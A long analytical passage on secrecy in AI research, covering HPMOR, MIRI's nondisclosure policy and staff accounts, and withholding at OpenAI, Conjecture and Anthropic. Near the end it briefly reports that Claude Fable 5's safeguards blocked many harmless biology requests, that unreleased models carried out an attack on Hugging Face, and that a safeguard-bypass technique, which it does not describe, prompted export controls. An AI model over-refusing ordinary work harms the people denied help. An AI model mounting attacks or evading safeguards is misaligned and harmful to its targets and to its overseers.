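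The institute's motive for secrecy differs from every motive in the novel, because nobody in HPMOR is racing to build something first and build it safely. The institute's rivals could know what it was trying to do, but it needed them to lack the results for years. Dumbledore, by contrast, would lose his advantage the moment Voldemort heard about Partial Transfiguration.

Critics doubted that a lead of this kind could last. One replied that a firm can hide a small trade secret, but not a large body of knowledge when people and information move so freely. Bostrom had raised a similar possibility, that weapons secrets might leak faster as the gap between the leader and everyone else grows. A leader who rushed ahead might then gain nothing and make the world more dangerous, and would do better to advance slowly. One objection to Salamon's comparison was that nobody can discover differential equations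 without algebra, so a group that works alone has to find the algebra as well.

Another LessWrong reader suggested a rule based on both the level of risk and the number of people in the field. A low-risk discovery should be published so that others can find any risks that were missed. If the risks are high and many people work in the field, somebody else will soon find the same thing, so it's probably better to reveal at least part of it and start a discussion of the danger. Secrecy makes most sense when the risks are high and hardly anyone else is looking. Under this rule, an AI discovery that was worth hiding when the field was small may no longer be worth hiding once the field has grown.

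The institute's people also had ordinary reasons for discretion. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that he wanted more transparency and that the institute had started with almost none, but he opposed publishing the minutes of board meetings. Carl Shulman, another of its researchers, had pointed out that frank remarks about possible hires would hurt feelings, and Muehlhauser added that the staff would have to spend a lot of time justifying each decision. Salamon had sometimes said that explaining the institute's strategy in public would take too long, but she admitted that this had been an excuse and that she had really wanted to avoid alienating people and starting unpredictable conflicts.

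She deserves credit for the admission, and it illustrates a problem that Harry's regency raises in the story. The same few people withheld technical results because they were dangerous and strategic discussions because they were awkward, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the reason for their silence.

### What the novel itself changed

Yudkowsky planned to recruit people through his writing before he started the novel. In the comments on *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, someone who claimed to be a donor demanded to know why he was blogging when he should be saving the world. He replied that the institute had trouble finding staff and attracting good publicity, and that eight years of haphazard attempts hadn't fixed this. He therefore planned to write full explanations and eventually a book. Teenagers would read it, go on to other books and join the institute seven years later.

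He was talking about a book of explanations, but the novel could serve the same purpose. On his schedule, a teenager who discovered it in 2010 would have joined in 2017, the year before MIRI announced its policy. Readers saw early that fan fiction could attract recruits. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9*, one argued that fans of *My Little Pony* might be an even better "recruitment pool than the Harry Potter fandom", and encouraged another to write a rationalist story for them.

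The novel can draw someone into AI safety without persuading them to keep secrets. A reader who arrives through Harry's experiments may take their view of publication from colleagues, Bostrom or the history of nuclear physics. People also came to the field without the novel. A commenter on the 2008 essay credited Yudkowsky's writing in general with showing them that friendly AI was urgent, and planned to work on it.

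Even close readers could confuse different kinds of secrecy. When LessWrong revisited the essay in March 2012, in *[SEQ RERUN] To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (2012), one reader complained that the institute had adopted the essay's idea wholesale just because Yudkowsky had proposed it. Another replied that secrecy meant to spread ideas is different from secrecy meant to conceal them, and the first reader agreed. A third thought the novel was already doing well at what the essay was about, getting people interested in science and rationality. It did so openly, since anyone could read it for free.

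The vocabulary points away from the novel too. Researchers who withhold dangerous work talk about information hazards, and that term is Bostrom's.

By 2009, before he began the novel, Yudkowsky thought that some discoveries should stay hidden because of what others would do with them. He gave that belief to Merlin and, eventually, to Harry, and he also founded and helped to lead the institute that later put it into practice. The dated evidence therefore supports Yudkowsky as the common source of the idea much better than it supports the novel as the cause of the institute's secrecy. The novel may still have made the idea vivid or respectable for some of the people who worked there.

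## MIRI's nondisclosure policy and the accounts of people who worked under it

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep them internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

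Other staff wrote parts of the announcement, and Soares endorsed all of it. The policy applied to most of MIRI's work, especially a programme launched in 2017 and based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers to improve its performance. The finished network may work very well, but even its makers struggle to explain how. MIRI wanted to find an equally general method whose workings people could understand from the start. Soares didn't expect the method to sort pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use for it.

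### What MIRI means by deconfusion

Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and wondered what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked hard to develop after 1700. The best mathematicians of that time had been confused too, though they were no less able than he was.

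Soares thought people were still confused in this way about what it would mean to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. He feared that training an AI system to pursue one thing could likewise produce one that pursues another, and he admitted that he couldn't yet state the problem precisely.

MIRI's best-known example of deconfusion is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Engineers don't use it, but Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could have written down such a method, even in principle.

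### Why MIRI wanted to keep its work inside

Several of Soares's reasons had nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. People who had read its papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought outsiders would lose little by waiting for MIRI to condense its ideas, just as most scientists had lost little by skipping the notebooks and waiting for Maxwell.

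He also thought secrecy had the minor advantage of helping researchers concentrate, because they otherwise spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others. He noted that many start-up founders say they benefited from working in secret.

Of MIRI's reasons for the policy, the one that involved danger was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. Researchers, including Soares, reported that this fear made them flinch away from new ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas would be safe to share. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would leave without what Soares called a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". People said they thought more freely there. The policy therefore let researchers have an idea first, discuss it with colleagues and worry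 about publication later, so they would lose less time to a fear even if it turned out to be silly.

This is an unusual argument for secrecy because it would hold even if every idea proved harmless, as long as researchers couldn't tell that in advance. But the evidence for it came from researchers' impressions, and people can feel that a brainstorming session is going well even when it produces nothing that works.

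### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why MIRI couldn't simply publish its safe results and hide the dangerous ones.

The first is interval arithmetic. A computer usually stores a number as a single approximate value, and small errors can build up unnoticed. In interval arithmetic, it stores a lower and an upper bound instead. For a number between 2 and 2.1, for example, it would give a square root between 1.41 and 1.45. Working this out takes careful thought, but the only benefit is a guarantee about the size of the error, not a faster computer. If MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, because they would help people build safer systems without helping them build stronger ones.

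The second is probability theory. It can't recognise a cat by itself, and a programmer can build a network that does while hardly thinking about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the construction of systems that nobody knew how to control.

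The two kinds of insight can look alike when they are new. Soares thought it could take five or ten years to see where an idea leads, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays.

The second analogy only partly supports secrecy. Probability theory also gave people insurance, clinical trials and ways of estimating whether a bridge will fall down. Hiding it because it might one day have a dangerous use would have delayed all of these. The analogy shows that basic ideas can have large and unexpected effects, but not that those effects will be mostly bad. To justify secrecy, MIRI also had to believe that more capable AI was likely to arrive before anyone could align it, and that the result could be human extinction.

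The fear is also hard to reconcile with the hurry, because if powerful AI was only a few years away, MIRI's abstract ideas would hardly have time to influence how people built it. Soares acknowledged this, but he and his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if that time was very short.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected the policy to do substantial harm. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders, and raise money. Researchers elsewhere would miss ideas that might have helped them, though he wasn't very worried about this. Keeping secrets would also create friction and administrative work. MIRI hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but he thought it would probably bear most of the other harms in full.

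These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and many other people were already working to interest the wider field in AI safety, so it could be quieter about its research.

Readers soon pointed out others whom the policy would harm. In the discussion under Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, one reader worried about talented newcomers, who use an institute's published work to find out whether they're suited to the field. A doctoral student expected to be frustrated if he spent years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader saw a possible benefit in such duplication. Engineers sometimes have independent teams build the same system because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, though this works only if they eventually compare their results.

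### How Soares's reasons compare with Harry's

| Reason for MIRI's secrecy | Does it depend on danger? | Closest case in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment insights might advance capabilities | Yes | Harry fears what Muggles would do with magic |
| MIRI can release a result later but can't take it back | Mostly | Harry won't tell Quirrell the Patronus secret |
| Researchers think more freely in closed rooms | Partly | None |
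| Half-formed ideas are of little use to others | No | None |
| Researchers focus better without an audience | No | None |
| MIRI is in a hurry | No | None |

The novel anticipated the first reason fairly well. Like Harry when he thinks of telling the Muggles about magic, Soares worried about people who meant no harm. But Harry can name specific catastrophes, whereas Soares could say only that nobody could rule out MIRI's ideas leading to something dangerous, which made his fear much harder to check.

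The second reason resembles Harry's reflection that he can't untell a secret. Soares wanted to keep open the choice of sharing a finding with everyone, a few trusted groups or nobody. He conceded that waiting gives others less time to build on a result and may lead them to waste effort finding it for themselves.

In the novel, the need for secrecy inhibits free thinking. Harry says in the graveyard that he can't even try to think of ways to destroy the world in case somebody steals the thought. MIRI's nondisclosure policy was supposed to remove that kind of inhibition. Soares's argument also doesn't involve surprising an enemy, which is the reason for hiding Partial Transfiguration.

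Soares names *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* once, near the end of the announcement, in a list of suggested reading for people who might want to work at MIRI but find its outlook strange. The listing is good evidence that MIRI used the novel for recruitment, but Soares doesn't mention the novel when he explains the policy. He attributes the policy's timing to money, the growth of outreach elsewhere and what MIRI had observed in its closed rooms.

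MIRI was also cautious before it had a formal policy. In a passage that Soares quotes, Anna Salamon, by then on MIRI's board, recalls that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She adds that MIRI did something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of rational choice.

### Jessica Taylor's account

The most disturbing description of secrecy at MIRI comes from Jessica Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and left before Soares announced the policy, so she can describe the period when the secrecy was developing but not how the formal policy worked.

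By her account, MIRI became very secretive around 2017, after its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Managers told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, since someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

The pressure extended to public discussion. People discouraged Taylor from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the question would make advanced AI come sooner. She later did similar forecasting work in public and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. She also says people tried hard to persuade her that she was endangering the world merely by talking openly about AI in the abstract.

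In October 2017, Taylor had a psychotic break involving psychedelic drugs and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She asks whether this is surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to take seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world.

Taylor's account of what people told her is first-hand, but others dispute her explanation of her illness. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that most of the breakdowns she described involved a separate social circle, which had recruited from the network around MIRI and encouraged drug use and distrust of institutions. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. In her reply, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor noted that her original post's score had fallen from over 200 points to 61 while his comment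 had reached 382. The votes suggest that many readers found him more convincing, but they don't show what made her ill.

Soares also replied, saying he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but felt she had misunderstood some of their conversations. For instance, she had described an idea for using advanced AI as something that "we" must do. He said he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had never been especially confident in the plan. Neither of the two examples he gave concerned the secrecy rules.

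Another commenter defended those rules by comparing them with government work, where colleagues often can't discuss their projects or even admit that a project exists. Taylor replied that the rule against asking hid only who was working on something secret, and that knowing that would hardly help anyone build an AI system. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. Quirrell similarly advises Harry to admit that there is a secret about the Patronus but not to explain it.

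Her alternative does seem better. She also inferred that the rule may really have served to control people by isolating them, perhaps without anyone intending it. That is possible, but organisations also adopt clumsy rules because they are in a hurry or have little experience of keeping secrets. One commenter suggested that researchers might have found silence easier than working out what they could say, but Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory.

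If her description is right, MIRI lost much of the internal collaboration that is one of the main advantages of a closed institute, because researchers couldn't ask colleagues what they were working on. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argued that an organisation can reconcile collaboration with secrecy by being open on the inside and closed to the outside, but that MIRI had failed to do this.

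### What became of the secret research

Soares was optimistic about the new programme in 2018, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually open the way to solving all the basic problems of alignment. Reviewing that year, MIRI (2019) reported steady and significant progress, though slower than it would have liked. By December 2019 it was still reporting steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

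A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to different experiments.

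MIRI's failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails and MIRI might have failed just as completely in public. The policy did make the failure less useful to everyone else. Outsiders learned that MIRI had looked for an alternative to gradient descent and hadn't found one, but they couldn't examine what it had tried. Even Soares couldn't tell them which of his three explanations was right.

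Secrecy also weakened one of MIRI's checks on its own progress. At the start of 2018, Scott Garrabrant, who led its more traditional theoretical research, publicly predicted how much progress it would make that year. He then scored the published results on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest.

| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
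| Embedded world-models (how an agent can represent a world that contains it) | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (how to hand a task to a more capable agent) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop a system's parts from working against one another) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of the prediction in three of five areas and exceeded it in none. MIRI warned that these scores didn't reflect its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. That may well be true, but nobody outside MIRI could check it. MIRI made no new predictions for 2019 because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose, so secrecy ended an unusually honest practice that had let outsiders hold it to account.

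### A team without outside critics

The best evidence about how secrecy affected research at MIRI comes from a small team that worked there later. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a written conversation that several other members of the team joined. Kwa was at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, first full-time and then quarter-time. Soares advised the team for about four hours a day, one week in six.

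Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas even from this team, because he thought they were close to insights about capabilities. The team could discuss among themselves what he did share, but Kwa understood that they needed Soares's approval to share it further. Kwa said that Soares and Yudkowsky were thought to have a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread to them and then to a company such as OpenAI.

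The rule was very hard to apply. The project was meant to help the team absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea they had might have come partly from him. Before sharing one, they would have needed a long discussion of which insights it was based on. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

Kwa thinks his team was too cautious. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. One problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. Critics of secrecy would predict that people spend months on a mistake because nobody outside can point it out, and this is the clearest first-hand example of that harm.

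Jeremy Gillen, another member of the team, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett, whose view fell between Kwa's and Gillen's, was disappointed with the results but thought he had learned things he couldn't easily have learned elsewhere. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication, so it is unclear how the team would have done without secrecy.

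People also disagreed somewhat about what the rules were. In the comments, Soares said that the team owed its duty of confidentiality to Vivek Hebbar, one of its members, and to Hebbar's judgement, not to Soares himself. He thought he might not have made this clear to everyone. If so, Kwa may have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had described the 2018 policy as similarly relaxed, saying that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they could publish it without much bureaucracy. A policy meant to free researchers from worry can easily make them worry more if they aren't sure what it allows.

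Kwa suggested that a team could work openly until it began to produce impressive results, then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the team would have time to switch. Working openly at first would have given his team critics when it most needed them. The plan would work less well for the kind of idea Soares feared, whose importance nobody recognises for ten years.

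### Paying for work nobody can see

MIRI depends on donations, so its secrecy also created a problem for donors. One outside reviewer of AI safety charities argued that people shouldn't give money to an organisation just because it says its work is good. MIRI might be hiding important discoveries, but it might also have nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing it had exciting secrets, or be hiding something bad. The reviewer accepted that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent and sincere, but pointed out that talented people have often spent years in isolation on pointless work.

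A researcher whom MIRI funded agreed that it was fair to judge alignment organisations only by what they published. She made nearly all of her own work public because she avoided research that she thought would increase the risk.

Donors had mostly relied on MIRI's earlier public work. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had reviewed some of MIRI's papers before 2018 and been unimpressed. If people who discussed the episode on LessWrong remember correctly, it later gave MIRI a substantial grant because it liked the paper on logical induction. Under the new policy, MIRI would give funders fewer results of that kind.

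MIRI continued to attract funding despite the policy. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, including $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy and $529,000 on the recommendation of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for donors in effective altruism. The number of new donors fell by 27%, but Soares announced the policy only in November, and the previous year's total had benefited from a boom in cryptocurrency. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly two-thirds of that year's reported support. Its spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to more than $7.4 million in 2020.

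Soares feared that secrecy would make fundraising harder, and he may still have been right, since MIRI might have raised even more by publishing. But MIRI could clearly survive on money from a few large funders who trusted it. That made it less dependent on ordinary donors, who were in a worse position to ask questions.

One commenter proposed separating trust in people's ability to do secret research from trust in their advice. Funders could support such researchers, much as a university supports a tenured professor, without accepting their opinions on other matters. Someone may be worth funding for what they might discover in private and still give the public no reason to follow advice based on hidden beliefs. This distinction is sensible, and Taylor's experience with her blog post suggests why it matters. The people who told her that her forecast was dangerous could have withheld their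 reasons as dangerous too, leaving her no way to test them.

The question came up again during *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, when a reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent in recent years. The reader argued that withholding most of its work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to ask the public for money. An employee answered that MIRI's recent products included a book and research on how governments could control AI. The employee added that donors who wanted a specific, known result should give less to MIRI, because it makes unlikely bets and many fail. That warning is fair, but donors who accept a high chance of failure still need some way to judge whether the bets were worth making.

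### Was the danger real?

Soares said that outsiders had little use for MIRI's early ideas, but also that those ideas might help people build dangerous AI. These reasons seem to contradict each other, but he could reply that an idea with no use in AI today may be important to it in ten years, just as probability theory existed long before anyone used it to develop machine learning. Publishing the idea now would make it available to whoever eventually found the use.

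Kwa very roughly estimated the danger in his own team's case. He guessed a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for building more capable AI. If it was, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2% if the team was careful and 7.5% if it talked widely. When he had more faith in the methods, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the two risks about 7% and 22.5%.

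On Kwa's later figures, secrecy reduced the risk by about five percentage points. If a leak would do as much harm as success would do good, talking to outsiders would be worthwhile only if it raised the team's chance of success by more than five points. That would be a large gain for an inexperienced team with a small chance of success, so the secrecy is more defensible than it may look. But Kwa warned that he could hardly tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. If the true chance of usefulness was 1%, secrecy reduced the risk by only about a third of a percentage point, and a single conversation with a good critic could easily have been worth more.

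Soares made a similar distinction in his own defence. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, but he wasn't confident that any particular one would work, since most ideas don't. That is a reasonable basis for deciding what to post online, but a weaker one for withholding the same ideas from people he is trying to train.

So far, events have supported the sceptics. Progress in AI has continued to come from deep learning, and MIRI gave up on its alternative as a main project. Soares had said that the danger from MIRI's insights would matter less in this situation. But he couldn't have been sure in 2018 that it would arise, so the policy may have been a sensible precaution even if the danger never appears.

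By 2022, MIRI's staff were trying to share more of their general views about AI, because they had lost confidence in their own research and thought humanity's chances would improve if more people discussed the problem candidly. In early 2024, MIRI said policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it hoped to persuade governments to stop developers from building AI more capable than humans.

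MIRI can warn the public about AI while keeping technical results to itself, so this change doesn't amount to an admission that the policy was wrong. But an organisation that wants governments to act on its warnings needs strangers to trust its judgement, and its largest research project gives them little evidence for doing so. Another employee, speaking personally in the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing. The description fits the programme that began in 2017, though the dates don't quite match.

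If the programme did produce so little, MIRI could probably now publish a fuller account of it at less risk. Kwa says he worries less about sharing most of his own work because a year of effort led to nothing impressive. Soares could object that a failed alignment idea might still help someone build a more capable system. But other researchers may be trying the same approach, and an explanation of why it failed could save them years.

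## Other organisations' rules on withholding AI research, and proposals to bind everyone

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, released its Charter in 2018, some months before MIRI announced its policy. In it, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety research to become more important.

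OpenAI's policy is nearly the reverse of MIRI's policy of withholding alignment research. OpenAI assumed that it could tell safety research apart from capabilities research and share only the safety research.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried this approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more and stay on topic, though a good result usually took a few attempts and the program sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the trained model, the data and the training code. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

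OpenAI feared that people would misuse the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam, whereas MIRI worried mainly about losing control of an AI system. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss what AI researchers should publish.

In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study each before the next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

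| Date | Largest public version |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 117 million parameters |
| May 2019 | 345 million, with larger versions for selected partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion, the full model |

In August, before the last stage of the release, two graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, though neither had a background in language models. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done the same. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had withheld the data but published the idea, which was enough for these groups to replicate the model.

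When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Other partners showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's text.

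It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because the absence of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that nobody had much use for the model. The delay let partners study extremism and detection before release, but it also kept other researchers from checking OpenAI's results. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the week of the announcement, argued for release because its author thought that side had received little careful attention, but the author wasn't ready to say that OpenAI should have released the model.

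### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an alignment start-up, shared MIRI's view that alignment research can produce dangerous insights, and wrote detailed rules for its staff. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only knowledge that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The policy excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company.

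Conjecture's staff may not reveal information such as code and techniques for training networks faster. They also may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a technique that somebody else has already published. Bostrom would call such a disclosure an attention hazard.

Every project at Conjecture is public, private or secret. Staff can discuss a private project with particular groups, such as other alignment researchers, but can't post about it on forums. Each secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it. The project's leader chooses the level together with an "infohazard coordinator", who was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. Anyone may ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing.

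Opening up a project is much harder. Everyone on a secret project, and the coordinator, must agree before it becomes private. To publish it, they must all agree again and persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This protects against the unilateralist's curse, because no single enthusiast can release a result, but it also lets the most anxious member of a team keep the project hidden.

Conjecture avoided one rule that Jessica Taylor had criticised at MIRI by letting its staff say that they are working on something secret. If anyone asks, they should admit that the policy exists and explain the reason for it. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job, including senior managers. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, or a colleague does if the coordinator is the suspect.

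By default, Conjecture's staff share secrets aloud and keep them out of messages and documents. This resembles the Interdict of Merlin, and Yudkowsky was one of many people who commented on the policy. But Conjecture doesn't mention the novel, and people with secrets have always had good reason not to write them down.

### What Anthropic doesn't publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It does publish methods for making systems more helpful, honest and harmless, and research on whether those methods work. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only after public models had come closer to matching its abilities.

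A reader asked online whether Anthropic had made the right choice about which research to publish and which to withhold. Researchers at Stanford had just designed Hyena, a type of network meant to handle long texts with far less computation. They credited interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network. Anthropic publishes this kind of research as safety work. Hyena is a modest example of the spillover that Soares feared in 2018.

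An Anthropic employee replied that the company doesn't treat any field as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities case by case, with a formal review for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe. That may be right, but outsiders then can't tell whether the reviewers ever stop anything from being published.

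A company can also speed up the field without publishing papers. Another participant in the discussion ranked the options by how much they accelerate AI. Building nothing is best, followed by building a system in complete secrecy, letting competitors find out about it, demonstrating it and selling it. Anthropic moved a long way down this list. One critic later complained that its leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier of capabilities, and then released models that did.

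### Restricted models in 2026

In 2026 the companies' most visible restrictions limit who may use a model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

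OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted versions of its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The danger is more concrete than it was with GPT-2. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows.

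Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy, much as Harry's patients would be healed without getting hold of the Philosopher's Stone. Anthropic can therefore adjust the restrictions after release, which OpenAI couldn't do once people had downloaded GPT-2. Fable 5's biology safeguards had stopped too many harmless requests, so in August 2026 Anthropic loosened them, cutting the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. It still barred work with dangerous uses, such as virology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

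The company doesn't always make the final decision. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a technique for getting round the safeguards. Both models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

OpenAI has also rewritten its founding principles, and now allows for periods when it will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* interprets this as OpenAI reserving the right to restrict access to its models.

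Anthropic and OpenAI both have much stronger models that they haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to keep future ones for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

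Unlike a secret, which does nothing until somebody learns it, an AI model can act while its makers keep it hidden inside the company. Unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company is also responsible for how it trains and uses models itself.

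| Rule | What is withheld | From whom | Who decides | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | An unspecified part of future research | The public | OpenAI | Safety and security |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, for nine months | Everyone but selected partners | OpenAI | Fake news, impersonation and spam |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Anything that might speed up AGI | Anyone outside the approved list or group | The project leader and coordinator, with a veto for every member | Faster AI progress |
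| Anthropic, 2023 | Most capabilities research | The public, including rivals | Anthropic, with a formal review for hard cases | Faster AI progress |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | The version with fewer safeguards | Everyone but approved organisations | Anthropic, and at times the US government | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology |

With GPT-2 and Mythos, the companies were mainly worried about malicious users. Conjecture and Anthropic withheld research because competent people with ordinary motives might use it to build something nobody could control. This reasoning is closer to MIRI's and Harry's.

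### Danger or trade secrets?

A company that hides a training method from reckless developers also hides it from its competitors, who may be the same people. Critics can therefore suspect that the company cites danger to protect its profits. Anthropic's stated reason for not publishing capabilities research may well be sincere, but a company that cared only about its market share would withhold the same research.

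When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size and training method out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said competition was the more important reason at the time.

The commercial motive alone could explain much of companies' silence about their research. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, looked for papers led by researchers at 317 AI companies, all private and worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced one, 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

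Ioannidis asked how else anyone could judge whether the companies' claims were true. Another researcher, Nur Ahmed, explained that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little by disclosing an advance. Google described the design behind today's language models in a 2017 paper and patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google to use it. These explanations don't involve danger. The study exaggerates how little the companies disclose, because it leaves out the blog posts and technical reports in which many of them now announce their work.

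Commercial secrecy can also hinder safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI soon said much the same. But according to two people who knew about the talks, until at least 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

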